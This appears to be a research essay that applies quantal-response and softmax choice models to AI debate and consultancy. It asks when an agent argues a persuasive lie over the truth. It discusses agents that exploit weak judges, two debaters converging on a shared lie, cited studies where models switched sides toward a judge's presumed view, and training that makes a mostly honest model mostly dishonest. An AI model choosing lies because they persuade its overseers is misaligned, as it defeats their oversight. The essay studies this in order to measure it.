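Benavoli and colleagues describe a rule in which the decision maker always takes the better option unless the two differ by less than some threshold. Below the threshold, it can't tell them apart and states no preference. An agent that had to choose anyway would pick each with equal probability. This rule would suit an agent whose estimates are coarse, for example one that sorts arguments into "weak" and "strong".

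*Quantilizers* offer another way to move between random choice and the best choice. A quantilizer picks at random from its top-ranked options, and narrowing that group makes it more selective. With only two answers, its choice depends on which one ranks higher and not on the size of the gap, so it resembles the fixed error rate. It's more useful with many options. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes agents that try to persuade a weak judge that an image belongs to one of ten classes by showing it 4 of the image's 36 cells. Against a judge that didn't learn during the experiment, a more selective consultant proposed the right class less often, by between 3.1% and 22.8% across six versions of the data, because it exploited the judge's flaws more.

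### Only the difference matters

Adding the same amount to both scores leaves softmax probabilities unchanged. Goeree and colleagues object that the size of people's errors often depends on the amounts involved. Someone is unlikely to be off by 25 cents in a decision about pennies but could easily be off by that much in one about hundreds of dollars.

Goeree and colleagues fix this by multiplying each payoff by a random error instead of adding one. With a suitable error distribution, the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their payoffs raised to a fixed power. This is another of Luce's rules, and Goeree and colleagues cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which it fitted better when payoffs ranged from a few dollars to several hundred.

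Suppose the reward is the probability the judge gives to the agent's answer. One judge gives the truth 0.9 and the lie 0.8, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.1. The difference is 0.1 in both cases, so softmax with $\beta = 0.1$ gives $q = 0.73$ for both. The power rule depends on the ratio, and with an exponent of 4 it gives $q = 0.62$ for the first judge and $q = 0.94$ for the second. Log scores turn softmax into a power rule, so we should use them if we think the agent compares its chances by their ratio, even if its actual reward is not logarithmic.

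The power rule doesn't work directly with Brier scores, because they are negative here. We would have to add a constant first, and the choice of constant affects $q$. The separate Brier scores in the running example are −0.08 and −0.32. With an exponent of 5, adding 2 to each gives $q = 0.66$, while adding 1 gives 0.82. Since no fact about the agent determines the constant, softmax seems the safer choice for Brier scores.

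The level of the scores can also matter because of how someone uses them. If a developer accepts any argument that gets the judge above 50%, then scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give the agent the same reward. In that case we should keep the softmax rule but replace the score with the agent's actual reward.

### One temperature for every question

An agent may know well what convinces a judge about arithmetic but have little idea what convinces the same judge about law, in which case it would have a lower β on the arithmetic questions. Research on people gives reason to expect such variation. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) mentions one study of auctions that rejected the hypothesis that the same noise distribution fitted every version of the game, and another study in which a single distribution predicted poorly across different games.

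Language models may vary even more. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that rewording the bluffing game raised one model's bluffing rate from 8% to about two thirds. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) cites several studies in which models' choices depended on the game, its framing and the information they had about their opponents.

One repair is to give each agent a level of reasoning as well. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) sets the inverse temperature to $\gamma k$, where $k$ is how many steps ahead the agent reasons and $\gamma$ reflects the context. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so some choices come from level 0, where the agent picks at random. If $\gamma$ is 5 and the average level is 1.5, a level-1 agent has temperature $\beta = 0.2$ and a level-2 agent has $\beta = 0.1$. In the running example, the agent then argues the truth 81% of the time overall. This share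 can't exceed 89%, however large the ASD is, because 22% of choices are made at level 0.

In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer let players differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs. For comparing oversight protocols, a simpler model with a separate β for each subject or type of question is probably enough. Fitting a separate β for every question would go too far, because the model could then fit almost any result.

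### Whose noise is it?

The noise in softmax choice may only stand for things the modeller left out, as Haile and colleagues also point out. In that case the agent may not be noisy at all, even though people often describe softmax choice as "noisy but rational".

We can see the difference by changing one assumption in Roger's noise model. Let the agent foresee some share of the variation in how convincing each argument will be, and let it always take the side it expects to do better. This agent makes the best possible use of what it knows. With $m$ at a tenth of σ as before, it argues the truth this often:

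| Share of the variation the agent can foresee | $q$ | β fitted to the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.08σ |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.28σ |
| All | 0.56 | 0.89σ |

The last agent knows the most about the judge. It lies on 44% of questions because the lie is more convincing on those questions. Its average convincingness is 0.57σ, compared with 0.1σ for the agent that always argues the truth. A modeller who knows only the average difference would wrongly conclude that the last agent is very noisy.

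When the modeller averages scores across questions, learning more about the judge can raise the agent's fitted β, because the agent responds to differences between questions that the average hides. If the modeller used the actual scores on each question, the fitted β would fall instead, as it should if β measures the agent's errors. So a rising β could mean that an agent has become less careful, or that it has become better at spotting which lies will work.

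The expected judge score (EJS) can also be wrong in this case. Multiplying average scores by $q$ assumes that the agent's lies are about as convincing as a typical lie. An informed agent lies when the lie is unusually convincing, so the judge will do worse than the EJS predicts.

Apparent noise may also come from options the agent can't compare. Benavoli and colleagues show that a person forced to choose between such options may choose differently on different occasions, which an observer would interpret as error. An agent might, for example, value both persuasion and honesty, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. When the truth scores higher, it is better on both values, so the agent always argues it. When the lie scores higher, the agent can't rank the two options and might choose either with equal probability, whether the lie gains 0.01 or 1. Softmax would fit this agent badly at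 any value of β.

### More than two answers

Most questions have many wrong answers, but experiments often allow only one. Kenton and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into two-way choices by keeping the correct answer and one random incorrect one. If an agent chooses freely among $k$ answers, and all $k-1$ false ones earn the same score, the softmax rule becomes

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + (k-1)\exp(-\text{ASD}/\beta)}$$

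When the ASD is twice the temperature, $q$ is 0.88 with two answers, 0.71 with four and 0.42 with eleven. Each false answer is as unattractive as before, but the agent has more of them to pick by mistake. Keeping $q$ at 0.88 with eleven answers would require the ASD to rise by $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

False answers usually differ in how convincing they are, and the temperature then determines how much their number matters. Suppose the judge gives the truth 0.8 when the agent argues it, one plausible lie 0.6, and each of nine far-fetched lies 0.1. With log scores and $\beta = 1$, the agent argues the truth 35% of the time, compared with 57% if the plausible lie were the only alternative. At $\beta = 0.1$, it argues the truth about 94.7% of the time with or without the far-fetched lies.

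So the best lie is the one to test for a sensitive agent. If we kept one of the ten lies at random, as in the two-way experiments, we would usually get a far-fetched one. The average $q$ at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 0.995, and we would predict about a tenth of the agent's actual rate of lying. The benchmark's method is better in this respect because it has a model choose the most convincing wrong solution.

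### Duplicate answers

The formula for many answers relies on Luce's axiom from the diner's menu example, also called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The axiom has a well-known problem.

Gerard Debreu raised a problem with Luce's rule in 1960, and Blavatskyy (2023) gives it in its usual form. A traveler is equally likely to go by car or by blue bus. Then a red bus starts running, identical to the blue one except for its color. We would expect the traveler to still go by car half the time and split the other half between the two buses. But Luce's rule keeps the odds of car against blue bus at 1 to 1, and the odds of red bus against blue bus are also 1 to 1, so each option gets a probability of one third.

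The same thing happens if we list a false answer twice, once as "12 apples" and once as "a dozen apples". When the ASD is twice the temperature, the duplicate lowers $q$ from 0.88 to 0.79, although it gives the agent no new false answer to argue. In open-ended questions, an agent can phrase any answer in countless ways, so the prediction depends on how finely we divide the answers.

The usual reply is to group similar options, which gives the *nested logit* model that Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, presents as a way to relax the independence assumption. The agent first chooses between the truth and the group of false answers, and then chooses within the group. The within-group choice has its own temperature, $\beta_w$, which is at most β. If the group contains $n$ equally scored answers, the odds of arguing the truth are

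$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\exp(\text{ASD}/\beta)}{n^{\beta_w/\beta}}$$

When $\beta_w = \beta$ this is the ordinary softmax rule, and when $\beta_w$ is close to zero the number of duplicates stops mattering. With the ASD at twice β, the results are:

| False answers in the group | $q$, $\beta_w = \beta$ | $q$, $\beta_w = \beta/2$ | $q$, $\beta_w$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
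| 2 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

In terms of noise, grouping means that the agent's errors about similar answers are correlated. If it overestimates how well the judge will receive "12 apples", it makes the same mistake about "a dozen apples", so the second wording doesn't add an independent chance of error.

Someone still has to decide which answers to group together. Different wordings of one answer clearly belong in the same group. For math problems, it also makes sense to group wrong solutions that rest on the same misconception, since the judge will probably accept or reject them together. Putting every false answer in one group goes too far, because an agent that can choose among ten unrelated lies has more chances to find one that works.

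With more than two answers, the agent may also choose a worse option more often than a better one if it is much less certain about the worse one. Goeree and colleagues give an example with options worth 1, 2 and 3, in which the error on the first has a variance of 10 and the others have almost none. The middle option almost never looks best, because the agent can see that the third is better. The worst option looks best whenever its error exceeds 2. The paper says this happens about half the time, but for a normal error with that variance it happens 26% of the time. An agent might likewise pick an outlandish lie over a plausible one because it is much less certain how the judge would react to it.

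### When the opponent also chooses

In the benchmark's debates, the agent's score depends only on its own choice and the judge, because the opponent always gets the other answer. But some protocols let both debaters choose, and the image experiments led their author to recommend allowing both to propose the same answer. The agent's score for arguing the truth then also depends on what the opponent is likely to argue, and the same is true for the opponent.

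*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extends softmax choice to games in which each player's expected scores depend on the other player's choices. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player chooses by a noisy rule such as softmax, using the expected scores that follow from the other player's actual choice probabilities. The two players' probabilities have to be consistent with each other, so we find them by solving an equation instead of calculating them directly from a formula.

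Here is an invented example in which each debater's reward is the judge's probability for the answer it argued:

| | Opponent argues true | Opponent argues false |
|---|---|---|
| Debater argues true | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Debater argues false | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the debaters disagree, the judge leans toward the truth. If they agree, the judge mostly believes them, even when they are both wrong. Suppose the opponent argues the truth with probability $q$. Arguing the truth then earns $0.9q + 0.7(1-q)$ on average, and arguing the lie earns $0.3q + 0.8(1-q)$. The difference is $0.7q - 0.1$. Since the two debaters are in the same position, both use the same $q$, which has to satisfy

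$$q = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(0.7q - 0.1)/\beta)}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the only solution is $q = 0.575$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the only solution is 0.997, so less noise makes both debaters almost always truthful. But at $\beta = 0.02$ there are three solutions, at about 0.009, 0.068 and 1. At the first, both debaters lie more than 99% of the time. Neither gains by switching to the truth, because a debater gets 0.7 for arguing the truth alone and 0.8 for joining the lie.

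The judge's average probability for the truth is 0.68 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.90 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.02$ it is 0.90 if the debaters settle on the truth and 0.21 if they settle on the lie. There is more than one solution only when $\beta$ is below about 0.023. Above that, the debaters can't settle on the lie because each argues the truth by mistake too often for the other to count on agreement.

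If each debater repeatedly adjusts to what the other has been doing, the solution a pair reaches depends on where it starts. A pair that starts with $q$ above the middle solution, 0.068, moves toward the truth, and a pair that starts below it moves toward the lie. So at this temperature, both debaters would have to start by lying more than 93% of the time to end up at the lie. This threshold rises toward 1/7 as β goes to zero, so a more sensitive pair can reach the shared lie even if it starts out somewhat more honest.

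McKelvey and Palfrey's method singles out one solution by starting at infinite β, where everyone chooses at random, and following the solution as β gradually falls. In this game the path runs from 0.5 through 0.575 and 0.997 to 1, so it leads to the truth. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which solution the method selects in other two-player games of this kind. The method gives a sensible prediction for debaters that begin by choosing at random, but not for two copies of a model that already tends to repeat a popular misconception.

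The trap also depends on the judge. If a lone truth-teller scored 0.9 against a lying opponent, arguing the truth would score higher than joining the lie, and the false solution would disappear at every temperature. Designers of a protocol that lets debaters agree should therefore test how the judge treats a single dissenter.

Quantal response equilibrium keeps the assumptions of the one-agent rule and also assumes that each debater knows how often the other will lie and that the two choose independently. Independence looks doubtful for two copies of the same model, and *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* drops that requirement. If both copies always made the same choice and $q$ stayed at 0.575, the judge's average probability for the truth would be 0.60 instead of 0.68, because there would be no disagreements to help the judge.

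### Can the model fit anything?

Quantal response equilibrium became popular because it matched people's behavior in many experiments where perfectly rational play did not. Haile and colleagues showed that a good match may be very little evidence for the model. If we can choose the distribution of the errors freely, the model can reproduce any pattern of choices in any game, even if we require the errors on different actions to be independent and to average zero.

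The construction also works for a single agent. Suppose the truth scores 1 point higher than the lie, and we want the model to predict that the agent lies 90% of the time. Following an example by Goeree and colleagues, we let the agent always judge the truth accurately, but overrate the lie by 2 points in 90% of cases and underrate it by 18 points in the other 10%. The agent then lies 90% of the time, and its noise is "unbiased" because the average error is zero. Nobody would propose this distribution in advance, but the general definition allows it.

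Goeree and colleagues reply that we should put conditions on the choice probabilities themselves. An action must become more likely when its payoff rises, and an action with a higher payoff must be more likely than one with a lower payoff. The probabilities must also change smoothly and never reach zero. Many choice rules besides softmax meet these conditions, but in one game that Goeree and colleagues analyze, only a sixth of all possible outcomes satisfy them. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) developed a test that doesn't assume a particular noise distribution and applied it to laboratory data.

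Fixing the noise as softmax is a much stronger restriction, but in simple cases the model can still be hard to refute. Suppose we observe how often the debaters in the invented game argue the truth, and look for a β that explains it. Some β fits any $q$ above 1/2 or below 1/7, so only a value between those two would contradict the model. A single agent with a single ASD is even easier to fit, because some β matches any $q$ as long as the agent favors the higher-scoring side.

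Haile and colleagues therefore recommend comparing behavior across related games while limiting how the noise can change between them. For an arguing agent, that means estimating β from questions with one range of score differences, then using the same value to predict the agent's choices on questions where the differences are larger, smaller or reversed.

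## Testing the model on agents that choose their own side

Every question is a tie under OpenTrust. But when Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue on a sample of GSM8K math problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

A leaning $L$ of 9 to 1 accounts for this rate. Taking logarithms of the formula with a leaning gives a straight line:

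$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log L + \frac{\text{ASD}}{\beta}$$

The leaning raises or lowers the whole line, and β sets its slope. The line crosses zero at an ASD of $-\beta \log L$, where the agent is equally likely to argue either answer. With $L = 9$, arguing the lie has to score about $2.2\beta$ more than arguing the truth for the agent to choose it half the time.

However, the 90% may not measure honesty. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues told the model which answer was correct, it argued for that answer every time, so the misses in the first condition may be problems the model got wrong. A model that solves 92% of the problems and always argues for the answer it believes would appear to have a leaning of 11.5 to 1, but that ratio would measure its skill at arithmetic.

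This affects our predictions when lying scores higher. If the second condition had 100 problems and the model never lied, we could be 95% confident that it lies less than 3% of the time in a tie, so its leaning toward the truth would be at least 32 to 1. If the lie then scores 0.288 higher and $\beta = 0.1$, an agent with a leaning of 32 would argue the truth 64% of the time, compared with the 34% calculated earlier for a leaning of 9. However, naming the correct answer may have acted as an instruction to argue for it, so the 100% may overstate the model's honesty.

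The agent may also not have accounted for this judge believing anything. Most judges are easier to convince of correct arithmetic than of a mistake, so an agent that expected an ordinary judge would expect the truth to score higher. If it expected an advantage of $2.2\beta$, it would argue the truth 90% of the time even with no leaning toward the truth. A single rate at a single score difference can't distinguish between these explanations.

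### Estimating the leaning and the temperature

To estimate $L$ and β together, we need choices at several score differences. For each question, the experimenter first measures the ASD in the usual way, by assigning the agent each side in turn. Then, in a new conversation, the agent picks its own side before the same judge. Here are some invented results, grouped by ASD:

| ASD | Truth argued | Odds of true over false | Log odds |
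|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 0 | 75% | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 93% | 13.3 | 2.59 |

The log odds rise by about 1.5 for each point of ASD. This slope is $1/\beta$, so β is about 0.67. In a tie, the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of the truth, which is the agent's leaning. The line crosses zero at an ASD of about −0.73, so this agent lies more often than not when the lie earns over 0.73 more than the truth.

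Real score differences vary from question to question, and we don't need to group them. Logistic regression finds the $L$ and β that make the observed choices most probable. If $y_i$ is 1 when the agent argues the truth on question $i$ and 0 when it lies, the regression maximizes

$$\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i) \,\right]$$

where $q_i$ is the model's probability for that question. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions:

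$$\sum_i (y_i - q_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i \text{ASD}_i\,(y_i - q_i) = 0$$

The fitted model therefore predicts as many true answers as the agent gave. It also matches the total ASD on the questions where the agent gave true answers, and this second condition ties β to the scores.

With 100 questions at each of the three score differences, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.53 to 0.91 for β and 2.2 to 4.1 for the leaning. With only 20 at each, the intervals widen to 0.42 to 1.65 for β and 1.5 to 6.0 for the leaning. An experiment of the benchmark's size, 100 questions in all, would give only a rough estimate of an agent's temperature.

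If an agent always takes the higher-scoring side, the best-fitting slope is infinite, and if it never lies, the best-fitting leaning is infinite. In either case, regression software may print a large, meaningless number, so it's better to report a bound, like the 32 to 1 above.

The regression also can't distinguish the habit of honesty described earlier from valuing honesty at $\beta \log L$, here 0.73 points. To tell them apart, we would have to change β, perhaps by letting the agent practice with the judge. If practice halved β, an agent with the habit would still be honest in 75% of ties, while an agent that values honesty at 0.73 points would be honest in 90%.

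Omitting the leaning can badly distort the estimate of β. Suppose the agent in the table faces only questions with an ASD of 0.5 or 1, in equal numbers. It argues the truth on 86% of the first group and 93% of the second. If we fit the plain rule, with $L$ fixed at 1, we get a β of about 0.33, half the real value, because we attribute all of the agent's truthfulness to its interest in the score. If the lie then earned 0.5 more than the truth, we would predict that the agent argues the truth 18% of the time, when the real figure is 58%.

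### What can spoil the estimate

The measured ASD contains errors because a judge may react differently to two arguments for the same answer. Suppose the agent in the table faces questions whose real score differences have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 0.5. The regression would then give a β of about 1.4 and a leaning of about 4 to 1, instead of the real values of 0.67 and 3 to 1.

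β rises because extreme measurements are partly luck. A question with a measured ASD of 2 usually has a smaller real one, so the agent's choices vary less across the measured values than they would across the real ones. The leaning rises because the truth pays on most of these questions, so a question that measures as a tie usually favors the truth slightly. Averaging four runs on each side brings the estimates to about 0.85 and 3.4.

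We can find out how much of β comes from this error by running the same analysis on a simple program that drafts an argument for each side, has the judge score each one separately, and submits the one with the higher score. This program has no leaning and makes no errors about the scores it sees. If the regression on a separate set of measurements gives a β of 0.3 for the program, a real agent with the same estimate may be just as sensitive to its score as the program is.

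A more serious problem is that on easy questions, the judge is probably harder to fool, so the ASD is high, and the agent is also more likely to know the right answer. For example, an agent that ignores its score and always argues what it believes could be right on 98% of easy questions, which have an ASD of 1, and 75% of hard ones, which have an ASD of 0. The regression would give this agent a β of 0.36 and a leaning of 3 to 1, making it seem quite responsive to a score it ignores.

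Comparing the agent's choices on the same question before two different judges avoids this. Suppose the agent argues the truth 60% of the time when the judge's ASD is −0.5, and 80% of the time when it's +0.5. The ASDs differ by 1 and the log odds by 0.98, so β is about 1/0.98, or 1.02. The agent's knowledge of the question and any leaning it has on it are the same in both cases, so they cancel out. This works only if the agent learns enough about each judge to tell them apart.

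The scores of assigned lies can also distort the estimate. In their 2026 study of how debate changes judges' beliefs, Carro and colleagues required every debater to stick to a general position throughout, because they worried that models fine-tuned to be truthful would otherwise drift toward a shared view. If the agent argues assigned lies weakly but would argue in earnest for a lie it chose, the measured ASD is too high. An excess of 0.3 on every question would lower the estimated leaning of the agent in the table from 3 to about 1.9. The agent would then look less honest when free to choose because it was reluctant to lie when told to.

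Most datasets also contain too few questions on which the agent would score higher by arguing the incorrect answer. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters separately on arguing correct and incorrect answers, and all five had a higher rating for correct ones. That's encouraging for debate, but it makes the leaning hard to estimate. Suppose we ask the agent in the table 300 questions, a third each at an ASD of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The 95% interval for β would run from 0.38 to 2.8, and the interval for the leaning from 1.1 to 8.2. The same number of questions at −1, 0 and 1 gave intervals several times narrower.

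Judges with false beliefs are one source of such questions. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the development. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is more likely to accept that US policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters their sides and didn't tell them what the judges believed, so the results don't show which side an agent would choose. But if we told a consultant what the judge believes and let it pick a side, the same materials would provide many cases where it could expect a higher reward for lying.

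### Choosing a side for a described judge

The closest existing experiment to this used questions with no correct answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took a model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145.

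They then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge and win, and asked which side it would defend. In one condition, the prompt described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's belief. For a model that put duty ahead of retribution, the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. In the other condition, the prompt did not describe the judge.

When the judge was described, the models often switched to the view that the judge presumably held. They rarely switched without a description, and the difference was statistically significant both when the model would face an opponent and when it would argue alone ($p < 0.0001$ in each case).

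To apply the softmax model here, we replace "true" with "the view the agent expressed earlier", so the leaning becomes a preference for defending that view. An agent that defends its earlier view when it knows nothing about the judge may have a large leaning, or it may expect the judge to share its opinion. Switching sides when it knows the judge disagrees is consistent with responding to the score it expects.

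However, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every contest with instructions to be objective and not to play the character, so the judge didn't hold the described views. The models also won more often when they argued for their own beliefs. Switching sides therefore probably lowered their chances of winning, and their choices followed the score they expected rather than the one they would get.

The softmax rule would have failed badly if we had fitted it to the measured scores. The same judge would have decided the contest in both conditions, so describing a fictional character can't have changed the real reward for each side by much, yet the choices changed a lot. In the condition with a description, the models often picked the side that tended to lose, so the fitted β could even be negative. The rule might still describe the choices well if we used the scores the models expected.

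We can't calculate β from this experiment, because nobody recorded those expectations. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model kept its view 95% of the time without a description and 40% of the time with one. The log odds of keeping its view fall by 3.35. If the model expected equal chances without the description and expected its own view to score 0.5 lower with it, β would be 0.15. If it expected its view to score only 0.2 lower, β would be 0.06.

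In the plain model, β combines how strongly the agent responds to the scores it expects with how well it understands the judge. An experimenter could separate the two by asking the agent, before it chooses, what probability it thinks the judge would give each answer. Regressing its choices on these forecasts would show how strongly it responds to them, and comparing the forecasts with the measured scores would show how well it understands the judge. The difference might matter a lot to a developer, because an agent that responds strongly to bad forecasts could become much better at choosing persuasive lies just by learning about its judge.

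Another possible explanation for the switching is that the models tend to agree with whoever they're talking to, regardless of whether this helps them win. To test this, one could describe the same judge but reward the model for something other than persuasion, such as clear writing. One could also describe judges who share the model's view. Carro and colleagues used only opposing judges, so we know how the models respond when their view seems likely to lose, but not when it seems likely to win.

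The models' success when arguing for their own beliefs also has more than one explanation. Carro and colleagues take it as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge picked the same side of a given question in 78–86% of its verdicts on average, whoever was arguing, and the researchers concluded that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge shared the models' opinions on most questions, arguments for those opinions would have won more often even if they were no better than the opposing ones. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant.

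The prompts probably also made switching sides look worse, because they kept describing the fictional judge while the models were arguing. A model that had switched may have written for a vindictive reader and then been judged by an objective one. Either way, the models scored higher when they argued for their own beliefs, yet they chose to argue against them.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would argue alone, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they would face an opponent. An opponent would be defending the view the judge supposedly already held, which might make a model's own view seem harder to win with. That could explain the OpenAI models' behavior but not that of the other two. Experimenters who compare the two protocols should therefore check whether the same β and leaning fit both, rather than assume they do.

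### Choices without a reward for persuasion

Kenton and colleagues' results on open debate and open consultancy can't test the softmax rule, because the model's "choice" of side was its direct answer to the question, and no score depended on that choice.

Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the correct answer in 88% of questions with an article to consult, 84% of questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. If we treated these rates as choices between tied answers, the odds in favor of the correct answer would be about 7, 5 and 2.5 to 1. The odds are lowest for images because Gemini gets more of those questions wrong, and there is no reason to think it is less honest on them.

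The experiment is more informative about what happens after a wrong choice. In open consultancy, wrong consultants were about as likely to convince judges as right ones. In open debate, judges noticed wrong choices much more often, though they were somewhat less likely to accept right ones. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training on the judge's verdicts is less likely to reinforce a model's mistakes in debate than in consultancy.

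How much this helps depends on $q$, the probability that the agent chooses correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges in consultancy are right 95% of the time when the agent chooses the correct answer and 10% when it chooses a wrong one, while in debate they are right 85% and 45% of the time. If $q$ is 88%, overall accuracy is 85% in consultancy and 80% in debate. If $q$ is 71%, it is 70% in consultancy and 73% in debate. The two are equally accurate when $q$ is about 78%. $q$ is above that point today, but could fall below it if the agent starts to choose lies because they are persuasive.

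We should be careful about putting a new $q$ into observed accuracies in this way, because the wrong choices aren't a random sample. Judges did worse against consultants who had "chosen" the wrong answer than against consultants assigned to it by the experimenters. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions the model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge finds them harder too. An agent that lied strategically would lie on different questions. It might pick ones where it knows the truth but the judge holds a popular misconception, and the judge's accuracy on those could be higher or lower.

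The critic that Elasky and colleagues used has a freer choice, since it can agree with a solution. But its decisions don't test the softmax rule either, because it isn't trying to win. An experimenter could test the rule by rewarding the critic for moving the judge toward its stated view and checking whether the critic starts to attack solutions it privately considers correct.

### What people give up to be honest

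Economists have run many experiments in which people can earn money by lying. These are a useful comparison because the experimenter sets exactly how much a person can gain from a lie. Typically, a person rolls a die in private, reports the result, and earns more for a higher number. The experimenter can't see any single roll but knows what the reports should average if everyone is honest.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data on more than 44,000 participants from 90 such studies in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*. On average, people gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. If each dot on the die pays a dollar, honest reports earn $3.50 on average and always claiming a six earns $6. Giving up three quarters of that $2.50 difference leaves average earnings of about $4.13.

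This fits the idea of a leaning, but it doesn't fit the straight line well, because larger payments made little difference to how much people lied. Suppose people have a leaning of 9 to 1 and tell the truth 75% of the time when a lie would earn them a dollar. Then β must be 0.91 dollars. For a gain of ten dollars, the model predicts that they tell the truth less than once in 5,000 occasions, far less often than people do.

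A mixture of two kinds of people would fit better. If three quarters of them never lied and the rest always lied when it paid, the overall rate of honesty would be 75% at every stake. A regression would give a slope of zero and a very large β, as if nobody cared about money, although a quarter of the people care only about money. The same thing could happen with an AI agent that refuses to lie on some questions and follows its score on the others. Asking it to choose several times on each question would show the difference, since this agent would make the same choice each time, while the choices of a softmax agent with a high β would vary.

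We shouldn't apply the human numbers to AI agents, because their reasons for honesty may be different. Abeler and colleagues concluded from further experiments that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. An agent may be honest because of its training, and may or may not care whether anyone is checking. The people in these studies also knew the truth for certain and didn't have to persuade anybody.

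The method itself carries over. An experimenter can tell the agent that it will get $c$ bonus points for arguing the false answer. This lowers the ASD by exactly $c$ without changing the judge or the question, so the agent's knowledge stays constant and the change in ASD contains no measurement error. The experimenter can also use the bonus to create as many cases as needed in which the agent scores higher by arguing the false answer.

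For the agent in the invented table and a question with an ASD of 0.3, the model predicts that the agent argues the truth 82%, 51%, 19% and 1% of the time at bonuses of 0, 1, 2 and 4 points. If an actual agent's rate fell to 60% and stayed there as the bonus rose, the straight line would be wrong for that agent. A β estimated from small bonuses would then greatly overstate how often the agent lies when the bonus is large.

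## What training does to the temperature

Training an agent to persuade a judge should affect β. In simple models, β can stand for how heavily training penalizes changes to the agent, how long training lasts, or how many arguments the agent drafts before submitting the best one. We can compare these using an agent that argues the truth 90% of the time before training, on questions where arguing the lie earns 0.2 more.

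### β as a penalty for changing the model

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which keeps the text from degenerating. The usual measure of drift is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the model argues the truth with probability $q_0$ before training and $q$ afterwards, the divergence is

$$D(q) = q\log\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

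which is zero when nothing has changed. Suppose training maximizes the expected score minus β times this divergence:

$$q\,s_T + (1-q)\,s_F - \beta D(q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero, as in the entropy derivation, gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,\exp(\text{ASD}/\beta)$$

This is the softmax rule with a leaning set by the starting model's odds. If the starting model is equally likely to choose either answer, we get the earlier trade-off between score and entropy.

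Our model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of arguing the truth, and the ASD is −0.2. After training, it argues the truth 88% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 55% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 14% at $\beta = 0.05$, with even odds at a $\beta$ of about 0.091. A weak enough penalty therefore turns a mostly honest model into a mostly dishonest one, although the reward for lying is the same in each case.

The number called β in a developer's training settings may not be the temperature. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* set this number, the penalty weight, to 0.5. The researchers trained on pairs of speeches and multiplied the difference in reward by another constant, 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy, to get the preference that the model should learn. Ignoring a small extra term, a model that learned these preferences exactly would have a temperature of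 0.5/7, or 0.071, in debate and 0.05 in consultancy. If we took 0.5 as the temperature, we would predict that our model argues the truth 86% of the time, but at 0.05 it does so 14% of the time.

Those figures apply to the choice of answer only if training compares speeches for different answers. In the self-play experiment, the researchers assigned each agent its answer, and both speeches in a pair were for the same one. Training could change how well the agents argued, but it gave them no direct reason to prefer either answer.

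The formula above also treats "argue the truth" and "argue the lie" as two fixed actions. A language model has many possible arguments for each answer, and training shifts it toward the ones that score best. Suppose the reward is the probability the judge assigns to the agent's answer, and every argument for the truth gets a reward of 0.7. Before training, 99% of the model's arguments for the lie get 0.5 and 1% get 1. Arguments for the lie therefore average 0.505, so the measured ASD is 0.195 in favor of the truth. At $\beta = 0.05$, the two-action formula predicts that a model that argues the truth 90% of the time before training will argue it 99.8% of the time afterward.

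If we apply the penalty to each argument separately, the model argues the truth only 69% of the time, because it has learned to use the rare lie that always works. Nearly all its lies now score 1, so the ASD measured after training is −0.298. With that ASD, the formula predicts that the model will argue the truth 2% of the time, which is too low because the formula leaves out the penalty for making a rare argument common. When an agent's arguments change a lot in training, we need to know the spread of the scores as well as their averages.

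### β as training time

Now suppose there is no penalty. In the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology, a type becomes more common at a rate proportional to its advantage over the population average. If arguing the truth is one type and arguing the lie is the other, then

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)\,\text{ASD}$$

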